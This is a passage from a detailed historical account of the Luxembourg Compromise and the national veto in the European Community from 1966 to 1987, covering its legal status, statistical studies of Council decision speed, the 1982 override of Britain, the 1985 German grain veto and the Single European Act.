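Suppose France rejects every offer and three months pass. On the Five's reading, a reasonable time has gone by and the chair may call a vote. The Five have enough votes, so the cut passes and binds France. On the French reading, the ministers must keep talking and the chair cannot call a vote, so the old price remains in force for as long as France objects.

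Given the vote weights, the two readings led to different results only when France stood alone or with Luxembourg. In those cases, a majority required Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands to vote together. The French reading could therefore prevail in practice if one of those four governments decided that a wheat price was not worth another boycott, even if France had not persuaded the Five that it was right.

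A successful vote might not have settled the matter either. France could have refused to apply the new price, and the Five could have taken it to the Court of Justice. Robert Marjolin, a French vice-president of the Commission at the time, later wrote that this was conceivable but absurd, because the Community "would have blown up". Couve asked a French member of parliament whether the Commission or the member states would face the revolt of the German farmers if a majority imposed a grain price on Germany. Van Middelaar, who quotes both men, concludes that the Five conceded the point about authority without saying so, because the Community could not enforce a decision against a government determined to resist it.

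### Legal status

British ministers twice told Parliament that the Compromise was not law. In June 1974 a member asked which treaty articles it had modified. Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, replied that it was "not a treaty or a formal international agreement" but a "practical understanding" that did not formally modify any article. In June 1982 another member asked which article it derived its legality from. Malcolm Rifkind, also a Foreign Office minister, answered that it recorded the positions of the member states in January 1966 and was "not a legal document" (Hansard 1982).

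The two answers give the same account of the law but differ in emphasis. Hattersley described something the Six had devised together, while Rifkind described a divergence between France and the other five. Rifkind answered less than a month after the Council had outvoted Britain, a vote that showed the government how little the understanding guaranteed.

The Six had not amended the treaty. Deschamps adds that they could not give it a binding interpretation either, because that power belonged to the Court of Justice.

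The Court came closest to addressing the question in Case 68/86, in which Britain challenged a directive that banned the use of certain hormones in livestock farming. The Council had adopted it by qualified majority in December 1985 under Article 43, the treaty's farm policy article. Britain, supported by Denmark, argued that the directive also harmonised national laws to protect consumers, and therefore also needed Article 100, which required a unanimous vote. It pointed out that the Council had previously used both articles together for such measures.

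The European Court of Justice (1988) rejected the argument in *United Kingdom v Council*. It held that the choice of treaty article had to rest on objective factors that a court could review. A mere practice of the Council could not override the treaty's rules, and so could not set a precedent that bound the institutions.

Britain also argued that two of the Council's own earlier directives required it to decide unanimously on five of the hormones. The Court replied that the treaty laid down how the institutions took their decisions, and that neither the member states nor the institutions could set those rules aside.

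Britain still won the case on a point of procedure. The Council had adopted the directive by written vote, which its rules allowed only if every member agreed to vote in writing. Britain and Denmark had not agreed, so the Court annulled the directive. The Council adopted a new directive on the hormones on 7 March, less than two weeks after the judgment, and companies soon challenged that one too, as a later ruling recounts (European Court of Justice, 1990).

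The 1988 judgment does not mention the Luxembourg Compromise, but its reasoning makes it hard to argue that the compromise created a legal veto. If an earlier directive could not commit the Council to unanimity where the treaty allowed a majority, neither could a press communiqué. An outvoted government therefore could not have had a measure annulled by the Court merely because the others had ignored its vital interest.

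The judgment did not end the political practice, however. It concerned the validity of a vote that the Council had taken, and did not oblige ministers to call a vote or to support a measure that a partner found intolerable. Couve had told the first Luxembourg meeting that majority voting was an option and not a duty. The Five objected fiercely, but he was largely right about what ministers could do in practice.

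### Veto, disagreement or founding settlement

De Gaulle treated the result as a veto. "Supranationalism has disappeared," he told his government on 2 February. "France will remain sovereign." Many textbooks also say that France obtained a right of veto in Luxembourg. Danescu comes close to saying so when she writes that the agreement requires negotiations to continue until everyone accepts a compromise. The agreement's second paragraph gives this as the French view, and she goes on to explain that the Five did not share it. The third paragraph would have been unnecessary if all six had agreed to a veto.

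Others have seen the text as little more than a record of disagreement. Two days after the meeting, Die Welt called it an "agreement to disagree". Noël later insisted that there was nothing in the Luxembourg accords and that they merely registered a difference of opinion, but he had spent his career in the institution that lost most from the crisis and had reason to play them down. The historian Piers Ludlow calls the outcome a "gentleman's disagreement", which fits the wording on the disputed point better than "veto" does.

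The description also leaves out that the six governments promised to seek unanimity on very important interests and listed farm decisions that they would take together. The recorded disagreement also left France in the stronger position, because it had warned its partners in writing that it would not accept a majority decision against its very important interests, and they resumed work with it on those terms. A Dutch official, Linthorst Homan, remarked that five partners had established that the sixth would violate the treaty.

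Van Middelaar goes much further, arguing that Luxembourg gave the Community its first rudimentary constitution. He suggests that it may deserve the place in European history that the Edict of Nantes, which ended France's wars of religion in 1598, has in French history. In his account, France accepted that it was legally bound by a treaty it could not change, while the Five accepted that, politically, a majority could not simply brush national interests aside. This let the Six enter the period of majority voting together without deciding whether a majority could overrule one of them on a matter of great importance. He sees agreeing to disagree as the basis of political life, so he does not think it a reason to dismiss the text.

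Pescatore's record supports part of this. Couve gave up on amending the treaty on the first day, and the Five made legal arguments but spent both meetings looking for ways to reassure him. Van Middelaar also explains why the text could bring France back without either side winning the argument. But the comparison with a constitution depends heavily on what came later. Spaak, who did as much as anyone to produce the text, thought the disputed situation would probably never arise, and Luns told the Dutch parliament that the result was a draw.

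Van Middelaar reads the second paragraph as an announcement that France would use a veto. He argues that this became a right to veto only when France first invoked a vital interest against a majority and the other governments gave way.

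## Seeking unanimity by habit, 1966 to 1981

France made the first successful claim to a veto, but others soon followed. According to van Middelaar, the Five made claims of their own even though they had agreed among themselves never to invoke the text of January 1966.

Use of the veto spread beyond vital interests. According to Deniau, governments accepted that each state was the judge of its own interests, then claimed a veto "at every other opportunity" as well. Majority voting survived only for administrative and budgetary measures. Danescu also describes vetoes over "sometimes minor issues". Deniau partly blames national experts, some of whom assumed that every question was important enough to need unanimity.

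Ministers had reasons to tolerate this. A government that let a partner's objection stand could expect the same courtesy when it was in the minority, and the Compromise did not oblige anyone to justify an objection. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and Deniau thinks new members with a stronger intergovernmental tradition reinforced the habit. The British government had understood before joining that the veto was part of how the Community worked.

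The practice therefore went much further than the text, as *Not dead yet. Revisiting the ‘Luxembourg Veto’ and its Foundations* (2017) points out. Ministers looked for consensus in nearly every case where a majority could have decided. As a side effect, they never formally rejected a proposal. Blocked proposals stayed on the Council's agenda, and unfinished business seemed to pile up.

### Counting vetoes and votes

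Governments seldom invoked the Compromise by name. The usual estimate is about ten times in the fifteen years after 1966. Votes were also rare. Van Middelaar reports the figures of Jean De Ruyt, a Belgian diplomat, for votes held in the Council:

| Period | Votes held | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1974 | 6 to 10 | about 1 |
| 1975 to 1979 | about 35 | 7 |
| 1980 to 1984 | about 90 | 18 |

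These figures are uncertain. Golub and Ovádek point out that De Ruyt joined the committee of ambassadors that prepares Council meetings only in 1982, so he cannot have counted the earlier votes first-hand. Jean-Louis Dewost, who headed the Council's legal service, remembered a few isolated votes each year, rising to about ten in 1980. The Commission reported that majority voting had become "standard practice" by 1977, while a Council report from the same year mentioned only a slight increase. The accounts agree that voting became more common during the 1970s, but they differ on how common it became.

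The number of vetoes is even harder to establish. In February 1986 a British member of parliament asked how often the veto had been formally used since 1973, by which countries and on what subjects. Lynda Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the Council had put off many decisions because one or more states opposed them, and that it was not possible to distinguish clearly between formal and tacit uses of the Compromise (Hansard, 1986). Three months later another member asked for a table of formal invocations by country and date, and she referred him to the same answer.

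Her reply follows from the way the Compromise worked, though it may sound evasive. The text did not prescribe a form of words, written notice or a register of claims. A minister might declare that a vital interest was at stake or merely say that his government could not accept the proposal, and in either case the president of the Council moved on without calling a vote. The estimate of ten therefore covers, at best, the occasions when a minister explicitly cited a vital interest. It leaves out those when nobody needed to, which could not be counted.

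But well-documented examples are scarce. *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, by the political scientist Jonathan Golub (1999), observes that even Moravcsik's detailed history of the Community contains only a handful of cases in which a state successfully demanded unanimity where the treaty allowed a majority. All concerned the common agricultural policy in the late 1960s. Historians describe other threats, over monetary policy or the admission of Britain, but every state had a formal veto on those subjects anyway.

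### The fisheries claim of July 1978

In one of the clearest cases, on 25 July 1978, Britain asked the fisheries ministers to defer a vote on Commission proposals for fishing agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands because they affected its "fundamental national interests". The Council did not vote. Chalker gave this account in a May 1986 answer (Hansard, 1986). She counted only one other British use of the Compromise, the failed attempt to block the 1982 farm prices.

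According to Hansard, Baroness Symons, a later Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the German presidency did not press for a vote because the British agriculture minister had told his colleagues that a majority decision would be unacceptable to him.

Britain needed this restraint because it could not have blocked the agreements alone. It had 10 of the Council's 58 votes, and a blocking minority required 18. Even with Denmark and Ireland, which had three each, it would have been two votes short.

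The minister did not use the Compromise's phrase, "very important interests". Neither Chalker nor Symons mentioned any argument about whether the British interest was real, or any test that Britain had to pass. The German chair took Britain at its word, although Germany had always opposed the veto in principle. Germany could accept the request without abandoning its own reading of the Compromise, because the Five had agreed in 1966 to delay a vote for a reasonable time. Britain had asked for a deferral, which had the same immediate effect as a veto because no date was set.

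The 1978 case also differed from the British claim of 1982 because the interest Britain wanted to protect was in fishing, the subject of the proposals themselves. This difference later proved decisive.

### Attempts at restraint

The Commission never accepted the habit of seeking unanimity. In June 1970 its president, Jean Rey, asked the governments to apply the treaty's voting rules more consistently, but Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, refused to give up the Compromise. Other governments suggested that ministers in a small minority should abstain more often, and only France and Denmark objected. In February 1974 Garret FitzGerald, the Irish foreign minister, proposed to end the "abuse of unanimity" in cases that did not touch a state's vital interests. By June the governments had agreed to give their ambassadors more flexible instructions.

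That December the heads of government met in Paris. Golub and Ovádek have reconstructed the negotiations from the archives. Governments' positions had changed since 1966. France, now under President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted a gradual return to majority voting and wrote the first draft. Italy wanted to go back to the treaty's rules. Britain objected to the French wording and insisted on a reference to the Compromise or to vital interests, but Germany would accept neither. Some governments wanted to define a vital interest or list the subjects on which no government could demand unanimity. Others thought that the Council could simply ignore an informal text.

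In the final communiqué, the leaders said it was necessary to renounce the practice of making "agreement on all questions conditional on the unanimous consent of the Member States". They said this applied whatever position each of them took on the conclusions reached in Luxembourg.

Golub and Ovádek describe this as a renunciation of the Compromise, but the wording is narrower. The leaders agreed to stop requiring unanimity on *all* questions and left each government free to keep its view on the important ones. Giscard said the same day that they would use majority voting as widely as possible while keeping the right to invoke a justified national interest. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, told Parliament a week later that the leaders had agreed no change at all in the practice. Wilson was about to hold a referendum on British membership and had a divided party to reassure, so he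 had reason to play down the result. But the text allowed both his reading and Giscard's.

In April 1975 the Commission proposed suspending import duties on a range of farm and fish products. It based the proposal on Article 43 of the treaty, which allowed a majority vote. Britain and France wanted Article 28, which nearly always required unanimity. The Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland supported the Commission's choice, and the other four governments took no side. Only Ireland opposed lower duties on several kinds of fish. Klaus Meyer, the Commission's deputy secretary-general, reported to his superiors in May that the prospect of a vote had made the Irish more flexible.

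Ireland gave way on salmon and crawfish tails but held out on mackerel and herring. In June the Council adopted the measure under Article 28 after all. It set the duty on mackerel at 15 per cent instead of the proposed 12, and on herring at 12 per cent instead of 8. The Commission had already dropped bitter oranges from the list to satisfy Italy. The Netherlands said it would have preferred Article 43 but accepted the change to reach a quick agreement.

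The ministers agreed on mackerel without any state claiming a vital interest. They changed the legal basis, which gave every state a formal veto, and then secured unanimity with small concessions. They regularly did the same with farm tariffs. In the two years before the summit, the Council moved ten of eleven farm tariff proposals from majority voting to unanimity, and in the two years after it, nine of ten.

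Golub and Ovádek also compared 1,616 proposals of all kinds from the same four years. The share open to a majority vote fell slightly after the summit, and the Council did not adopt such proposals any faster. They conclude that the leaders had little to renounce, because majority voting had worked all along. But the figures would look much the same if governments had kept up their habit of seeking unanimity after the summit.

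The heads of government tried again in December 1978, when, on Giscard's proposal, they asked three experienced politicians for practical ways to improve the institutions before the Community grew to twelve members. The three were Barend Biesheuvel, a former Dutch prime minister; Edmund Dell, a former British trade minister; and Robert Marjolin, the former vice-president of the Commission (CVCE, *The Report of the Three Wise Men*). Their October 1979 report (Biesheuvel, Dell and Marjolin, 1979) devoted a chapter to the Council. They wanted a stronger presidency and more frequent majority voting, according to the Penguin Companion to European Union's *Three Wise Men*.

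While preparing the report, the three men had asked the governments what they would accept. Van Middelaar, drawing on Marjolin's memoirs, writes that none of the nine favoured a majority vote when another member's very important interests were at stake. The nine included all of the original Five, so by 1979 the governments that had refused to recognise a veto in Luxembourg no longer wanted to override one. The argument had moved to how often states should use it. Another suggestion at the time was that a government using the veto should give its reasons in writing, which would have made it publicly responsible for the deadlock.

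### Was the Community paralysed?

Historians and political scientists have long blamed the veto for the Community's poor reputation in the 1970s. *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, from the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, sets out the conventional view that a "veto culture" helped cause the stagnation known as Eurosclerosis. Anthony Teasdale, whom Golub and Ovádek quote, wrote that "literally hundreds" of Commission proposals were stillborn as a result.

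Golub tested this by measuring how long the Council took to decide. He collected 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. (A directive is a law that sets a result for the member states to achieve through their own legislation.) By the end of 1996 the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were still pending and the Commission had withdrawn 121. Golub calculated the median number of days until adoption for each year's proposals.

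The median delay fell from 1,177 days for proposals made in 1974 to 236 days for those made in 1978, whereas the conventional view implies long and growing delays. The Council adopted about forty directives a year in this period, and the backlog was stable. The slowdown came only in 1979, when delays and the backlog both increased and the Council adopted fewer directives. Golub places the real "dark ages" between 1979 and 1983.

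Golub also compared proposals that required unanimity with those open to a majority vote, because a falling median does not show that majority voting was responsible. He used event history analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers use to study survival times, which can take account of proposals still pending when the study ends. In the model, a factor with coefficient *b* multiplies the time to adoption by *e*^*b*. For majority voting between 1974 and 1979, *b* was −1.36 and *e*^*b* was therefore about 0.26, which means that proposals open to a majority vote took 74 per cent less time than those requiring unanimity.

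If the veto had turned every majority rule into a unanimity rule, the two groups should have moved at about the same speed. Golub concludes that although ministers in the 1970s rarely voted, they still bargained knowing that the others might outvote them. Deniau similarly noted in 1984 that the risk of a majority decision made unanimous agreement easier to reach.

Golub attributes the slowdown of 1979 to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister that May and threatened to obstruct the Community's business until it reduced Britain's budget contribution. In his model, her arrival lengthened the time to adoption by 38 per cent for proposals that required unanimity and by 362 per cent for those open to a majority vote. If a proposal requiring unanimity took 100 days before 1979 and a comparable one open to a majority vote took 26, they would take 138 and about 120 days afterwards.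 Majority voting would then save 13 per cent of the time, down from 74 per cent.

This result is a problem for Golub's argument. A single hostile government should do less damage where the others can outvote it, but the damage was far greater for decisions that could be taken by majority vote. The most likely explanation is that ministers were unwilling to outvote a government determined to resist, as older accounts of the veto would predict. Golub's figures are therefore evidence against a general paralysis in the mid-1970s, but they are consistent with a veto that mattered once a government was prepared to use it persistently.

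### Decision speed after 1987

The Single European Act, a treaty amendment in force from 1987, extended majority voting to many more subjects. By 1988 majority voting applied to more than 80 per cent of newly proposed directives. Many scholars credited the change with freeing the Council to act, and some thought the Council now made decisions several times as fast.

Golub found no such acceleration. The median time to adoption rose somewhat between 1987 and 1991 and then climbed steeply, and by 1994 the Council was almost as slow as it had ever been. The backlog grew by a seventh between 1986 and 1992. The directives the Council adopted in 1987, when the rules changed, had spent less time under discussion than those of any other year in the study. If vetoes had been holding up old proposals, the Council should have passed many of them then. It had already cleared many old proposals in 1982,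 before the treaty was amended.

Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, a senior Commission official, had argued the opposite by comparing sixteen directives that passed slowly before the reform with twelve that passed quickly after it. Golub answered with examples from the same fields. Among these, the earlier chemicals directives took 5 months and the later ones at least 41. Each man chose cases that supported his argument, so the full data are a better guide than either list.

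According to Golub, the delays came mainly from the European Parliament's new role. The 1987 reform introduced the cooperation procedure, which gave the Parliament a second reading of many proposals and lengthened the time to adoption by 147 per cent. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 introduced codecision, which allowed the Parliament to reject a proposal outright and lengthened the time to adoption by 174 per cent. These procedures applied almost entirely to subjects decided by majority, so the extra stages offset the time saved by majority voting. Slow decisions after 1987 are therefore poor evidence that majority voting had failed.

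Golub also suspected that a new veto culture had emerged after Maastricht, because majority decisions without the extra parliamentary stages took 91 per cent longer than before. This finding is weak, because it was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in one of his three models and fell short of that level in the other two.

### Objections to the data

König (2008) argues in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* that the directives Golub studied are a poor sample of the Council's work. Golub left out regulations, which apply directly in every member state, because he regarded most of them as routine. König found that the proposals ministers needed to discuss between 1984 and 1986 included 133 regulations but only 20 directives. Almost half of the disputed proposals concerned farming, and in fisheries the Council did not use directives at all.

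This is a serious gap for the history of the veto, because the known claims arose in farming and fisheries. Golub's data could not have included the British claim of July 1978. But some of König's figures support Golub's view that directives were more contentious than regulations. Between 1987 and 1993, ministers had to discuss 27 per cent of directives but only 16 per cent of regulations.

König also doubts the explanation for 1979. Golub marked the years from 1979 onwards but did not measure what the governments wanted, so anything else that changed then could have produced the same result. When König estimated the governments' positions from party programmes, Britain under Thatcher was rarely at the extreme on trade or farming. Golub and Bernard Steunenberg revised the finding in 2007. They found that the Thatcher effect later reversed and sped up decisions, and they linked this to a change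 in her views after the Fontainebleau summit of June 1984. König sees hardly any change in the British position that year. Golub and Steunenberg also refined the results on the Parliament. The cooperation procedure outweighed the benefit of majority voting for the first eight months of a proposal's life, but after sixteen months the benefit was larger.

The two sides agree on the effect of the voting rule. König and Schulz (1997) studied all binding proposals made between 1984 and 1994, and they too found that majority voting shortened the process and the Parliament's involvement lengthened it. Their data start too late to settle anything about the 1970s. König notes that the official database was incomplete before 1984, which is a reason for caution about the earlier figures too.

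Golub and Ovádek have since answered the objection about directives for the years around the 1974 summit by also studying regulations and decisions (binding acts addressed to particular states or firms). They found that about 70 per cent of all the proposals were open to a majority vote. At any given moment, directives open to a majority vote were about five times as likely to be adopted as directives requiring unanimity, and regulations open to a majority vote were 43 per cent more likely to be adopted than regulations requiring unanimity.

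None of these comparisons proves that the threat of a vote caused the difference. The treaty kept unanimity for many of the most sensitive subjects, so proposals open to a majority may have passed faster because they were easier. The farm tariffs suggest as much. Golub and Ovádek classified proposals by the article the Commission had chosen, and half of the eleven tariff proposals that it based on majority voting before the summit passed within 68 days. But the Council had switched ten of those eleven to unanimity, so majority voting cannot explain their speed.

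Golub also did not weight directives by importance. He thought any ranking would be subjective, and asked whether a list of controlled chemicals matters more or less than a safety standard for toys. A few important blocked laws could therefore go unnoticed among hundreds of routine ones. He conceded that majority decisions might have been even faster without the Compromise, and that case studies might show it had stopped some crucial proposals. His data all come from after 1966, so they cannot show how the Council would have behaved without the Compromise.

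The best direct evidence on blocked proposals is a survey that the Commission prepared for the 1974 summit. It found only five proposals that could be passed by majority vote but were being improperly blocked by one or more governments. The Commission wanted more majority voting and so had reason to find as many cases as it could, which makes the number hard to reconcile with Teasdale's figure of hundreds. But the survey covered only proposals that had reached the Council. Officials who expected a veto could weaken a proposal in advance or decide not to write it, and neither the survey nor any measure of decision-making speed would show this.

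## The veto is overridden and majority voting extended, 1982 to 1987

Margaret Thatcher's dispute over Britain's budget contribution led to the first vote in which the Council openly overrode a claim of vital interest. The Community had to set farm prices every year, and farm spending took about two-thirds of its budget, so Britain could press for a refund by holding up the price decision. A Conservative Party briefing note, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The European Community* (1982), records that in May 1980 the governments agreed to refund Britain £1.5 billion over two years and to negotiate a longer-term settlement. Two years later they still had no settlement.

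### The vote of 18 May 1982

Peter Walker, the British agriculture minister, described the meeting to Parliament the next day (Hansard, 1982). The farm ministers had been negotiating since January, and the other nine governments had agreed on a package of prices. Britain still had reservations on particular points, and a general reservation on the whole package that it meant to keep until the governments settled the budget. The possibility of a vote had already come up in Parliament on 12 May, when the Labour spokesman assured Walker that his party, like him, would not accept a price policy "imposed on Britain by a majority vote" (Hansard, 1982).

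On 18 May the Belgian chair, Paul de Keersmaeker, whom the Commission had encouraged, announced that he would put the package to a vote. Walker objected that important national interests were involved and that discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. Denmark and Greece also protested, but the other seven governments adopted the package. A British diplomatic telegram, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKREP Brussels telegram 1992 to FCO* (1982), reported "scenes of bitter recrimination". The new prices became law two days later, and Walker accepted that the Council had passed them legally.

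The package needed 45 of the 63 votes, and the seven governments that voted for it had exactly 45. Britain, Denmark and Greece had the other 18, one short of a blocking minority. If any of the seven had refused to vote, even Luxembourg with its two votes, the package would have failed.

France was therefore needed to override the veto, a right it had itself demanded in 1966. Deniau reports that the French foreign minister, Claude Cheysson, said the Compromise must not apply to implementing measures, meaning decisions that carry out a policy the members have already agreed. Deniau also reports that France and Italy stated in the minutes that the Compromise had never been meant to let a state "paralyse the normal functioning of the Community".

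Cheysson's argument was awkward for France, which in January 1966 had obtained a promise that a list of common farm prices would be decided unanimously. The list covered the first common prices rather than yearly revisions, but the revisions could hurt a country's farmers just as much.

### Did the interest have to concern the prices?

The more lasting objection to the British claim was that it rested on an interest unrelated to the new prices. In Deniau's view, Britain wanted to delay the prices, which it did not dispute, until it obtained a larger refund. If that was an abuse of the Compromise, a government could claim a veto only to protect an interest in the matter the Council was deciding, not to gain something on another. The 1966 text contained no such condition, and the Council did not formally adopt one in 1982.

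Deniau was largely right about Britain's motives. The party briefing conceded that the main substance of the price agreement "was not objectionable". Walker said he would have sought smaller increases for milk, some cereals and Mediterranean products, but he treated these as points for further bargaining. His claim of a vital interest rested mainly on the budget.

Walker answered in the Council that there was a "direct and organic link" between the prices and the budget. The Commission expected the new prices to cost the Community over £900 million in a full year, and the British government put its own share at about £120 million. Walker also said that all ten members had already agreed, at a summit in London in November 1981, to deal with farm policy and the budget in parallel.

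Past practice also favoured Britain. Walker told Parliament that until then the Community had accepted each government's own view of its national interest, and that it would be hard to define every such interest. He said that Britain, Denmark and Greece, which joined after 1966, had done so knowing that the veto was part of the Community's procedures. Three days after the vote, Hurd, the Foreign Office minister, complained that a rule could not operate "to the benefit of some members of the Community but not of others", according to Hansard (1982).

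These arguments show that the price decision affected a British interest and that the majority changed the practice without warning, but not that Britain had to block the prices to protect that interest, because a refund could later make up for the extra cost. On 25 May, a week after the vote, the Community agreed to refund Britain £480 million for 1982, leaving it with a net contribution of £375 million. The override may even have helped Britain get the refund. Another telegram from the British mission in Brussels, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKREP Brussels telegram 1997 to FCO* (1982), had warned that only a budget decision that week could avert "a really acute crisis".

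Walker told Parliament that seven countries had destroyed the Compromise. Roy Jenkins, a former president of the Commission, said it had to apply to everybody or to nobody and could not remain intact after such a vote. In June, however, Walker said that France and Italy had sworn "their future allegiance" to it within minutes of the vote (Hansard 1982). He meant this as a reproach, but the two countries' position was consistent if they saw the British claim as an abuse of a practice they otherwise accepted.

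Britain wanted to keep the veto even though other countries had used it against British interests. In the same exchange, Walker said that another country had invoked the Compromise to block the last attempt at a fisheries agreement, which might have given British fishermen the policy they wanted.

### Stuttgart and Strasbourg

The British government now tried to get the veto in writing. In November 1981 Germany and Italy had proposed a "European Act", mainly to strengthen cooperation on foreign policy. By June 1982 their draft provided for more majority voting but kept a veto for matters that a state itself defined as contrary to its vital interests. Walker found it remarkable that both countries had just voted to override Britain.

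The veto was dropped during the negotiations. On 19 June 1983 the ten leaders signed the European Council's *Solemn Declaration on European Union* (1983) in Stuttgart. In it they called applying the treaties' decision-making procedures "of vital importance". They also encouraged governments to abstain where the treaties required unanimity, so that one reluctant state need not block the rest.

The leaders recorded their disagreement separately. Thatcher told Parliament that European Council meetings had no minutes as such, but that officials had listed each state's qualifications as "declarations for the minutes" (Hansard, 1983). In these declarations, five members said that discussion should continue until agreement was unanimous whenever a state considered its very important interests to be involved. Malcolm Rifkind named only Britain when he described the declarations to Parliament (Hansard,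 1983), but the other four were very probably Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland, which took the same position in the Council two years later.

Half the members had now formally adopted a reading that only France had held in 1966. If the other four were those countries, the five had 31 votes, and 19 were enough to block a proposal. They could therefore protect any claim they considered valid by refusing to vote. Rifkind described the May 1982 vote as an exception and said he expected the usual practice to continue.

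France supported the veto but thought governments overused it. President François Mitterrand (1984) said in *Speech by François Mitterrand to the European Parliament (24 May 1984)* that the Council relied on unanimity far more than the treaties suggested, and "even more than is provided for by the Luxembourg compromise". He compared the Community to the Diet of the old Kingdom of Poland, where any member could block a decision, and said everyone knew where that had led.

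The speech mattered because it came from the president of the country that had demanded the veto. But Mitterrand did not renounce the veto. He said that France had proposed keeping the Compromise for specific cases, without saying which, and he welcomed more frequent voting on important questions as the beginning of a return to the treaties. A year later, France accepted a German claim over the price of grain.

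### Germany and the price of grain, June 1985

The farm ministers settled most of the 1985 prices in May but left cereals and rapeseed for June. The Commission wanted to cut the common prices of both by 1.8 per cent. Michael Jopling, Walker's successor, told Parliament that the chair announced on 11 or 12 June that he would put the proposals to a vote (Hansard, 1985). The German minister, Ignaz Kiechle, then formally invoked the second paragraph of the Compromise. He said that the cut touched a very important German interest and that negotiations had to continue until everyone agreed. Germany had refused to accept that paragraph in 1966, and in 1982 it had voted to override Britain.

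Jopling said he had noted that Germany now supported the British view of the Compromise. He objected to the vote and refused to vote or abstain, and the ministers of Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland made similar statements. The chair held the vote anyway. Germany also refused to take part, which left only Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and the proposals failed.

| | Britain, May 1982 | Germany, June 1985 |
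|---|---|---|
| Interest claimed | budget contribution | grain prices |
| Matter before the Council | farm prices | grain and rapeseed prices |
| Partners that objected to a vote | Denmark, Greece | Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland |
| Votes of the claimant and these partners | 18 | 41 |
| Votes of the other members | 45 | 22 |
| Result | adopted | not adopted |

The German claim succeeded even though the chair had called a vote. Germany had ten votes and the other nine members had 53, so it could not have blocked the cut alone. Support from either Britain or France would have been enough, and Germany had both. The British refusal is the best evidence that some governments acted on principle, because Jopling wanted lower grain prices and told Parliament he regretted the failure to adopt them.

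Germany objected to the price cut itself, whereas Britain had objected to a price rise because of the budget. The German claim was therefore more relevant to the proposal, but relevance can explain only some of the votes. Britain, Denmark and Greece opposed a vote on both occasions, so the result depended on the governments that changed sides. France and Ireland voted against the British claim but supported the German one, and in 1982 either of them could have saved Britain's veto by refusing to vote.

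France had objected to the British claim as a misuse of the veto, and its behaviour in 1985 fits that explanation, but self-interest could also explain it. France had a large farm sector and may have found it easier to override a partner that was holding up a price rise than one that was resisting a cut. Thatcher's long budget campaign may also have lost Britain goodwill. Two cases are too few to separate these motives, but they show that even a claim based on a relevant interest was protected only if enough other governments refused to vote.

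### What the Commission did next

The German veto stopped the Council from adopting the cut, but the cut took effect anyway. According to Hansard (1985), the Commission decided on 19 June to adopt its own "precautionary measures", and in July, with the German minister still opposed, it announced that it would apply the 1.8 per cent reduction to cereals from 1 August, the first day of the new marketing year.

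The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 2124/85 of 26 July 1985 on precautionary measures* (1985) took 3.29 ECU per tonne (the ECU was the Community's unit of account) off the guaranteed price that public agencies paid for surplus common wheat, barley and maize. The Council had set no price for the coming year, and the Commission argued that if the agencies kept paying the old one, farmers and traders would sell them very large amounts of the new harvest before an expected cut. The existing rules on overproduction would have required a larger reduction, but the Commission considered that excessive for a temporary measure and chose the 1.8 per cent reduction already before the Council.

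The Commission relied on Articles 5 and 155 of the treaty, which set out the members' duty to cooperate and the Commission's general tasks. It said it was obliged to keep the farm policy running and that the Council remained free to set a different price later. Hansard (1985) records that a member of parliament asked Thatcher why Britain would not challenge the Commission's action before the European Court. She answered that it would not be useful to add to the uncertainty over cereal prices. Britain had respected the German veto in the Council but was unwilling to go to court over a price cut it supported.

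A veto can only block a decision, so it works best when existing arrangements continue without a new one. Grain prices had to be renewed every year, which gave the Commission an opportunity to act. German farmers may still have gained overall. *Grain mountain getting bigger*, an August newspaper report from Papers Past, described concessions worth $550 million that the Commission had offered to persuade Germany to lift its veto. Kiechle accepted them but kept the veto. According to the report, the concessions would add 5 per cent to West German cereal prices, well over twice the size of the cut.

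### A duty to explain

Nobody in the Council had tested whether a 1.8 per cent price cut threatened a very important German interest. Two weeks later Rifkind told Parliament about a British proposal to discourage abuse of the Compromise (Hansard, 1985). A state that asked for discussion to continue until everyone agreed would have to explain "fully and formally", in a special procedure of the Council of foreign ministers, why very important interests were at stake. Britain also wanted the members to vote by majority more often where the treaty allowed it, and to abstain more often where the treaty required unanimity.

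A farm minister would then no longer have been able to claim a veto before other farm ministers alone. The foreign minister would have had to defend the claim before colleagues who dealt with all the Community's business, which might have discouraged weak claims. But Britain did not propose to let those colleagues reject the explanation, and on its reading of the Compromise, the state claiming the veto would still have judged its own interest.

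Sir Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, said he had discussed the idea with his Community colleagues, including the German foreign minister, although they had not talked separately about Kiechle's veto (Hansard (1985)). The treaty the governments negotiated later that year did not include the proposal.

### The Single European Act

The governments wanted to complete the common market by 1992, but many of the necessary laws still required unanimity. They voted to call a conference to amend the treaty, but only by a majority. According to a chapter of *The Uniting of Europe*, the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, played a key role in this decision while presiding over the European Council. Britain disliked the idea of new European institutions but wanted the single market enough to accept being outvoted. The conference opened in September 1985 and agreed on a text by January 1986.

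The result was the Single European Act. Howe summarised its voting changes on 18 December 1985, in an answer printed in Hansard (1985). Majority voting, already possible under about forty articles of the treaty, would extend to many of the single-market laws for which Article 100 had required unanimity. Taxation, free movement of persons and employees' rights remained exceptions, and the text contained safeguards for human, animal and plant health. Some research programmes would also move to majority voting, as would any areas of environmental policy that the Council unanimously chose.

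Howe's list also included Article 28. In the 1970s, ministers had moved farm tariffs to this article because it required unanimity. Once it allowed a majority vote, they could no longer use it that way.

The Act did not mention the Luxembourg Compromise, and the governments did not formally repudiate it. *The Uniting of Europe* suggests that they had reached some understanding about returning to the spirit of the original treaties. On the day Howe gave his summary, however, Rifkind told Parliament that British policy was still based on the Compromise and that a state could ask for discussion to continue until everyone agreed.

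On that view, the Act widened the possible use of the Compromise, because the Compromise had applied only to decisions that the Council could take by majority. A government that lost its formal veto over a single-market law could now try to claim a vital interest instead.

The Single European Act extended majority voting, but Novak's *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to present day* finds that the number of measures adopted despite negative votes or abstentions has remained low since then.

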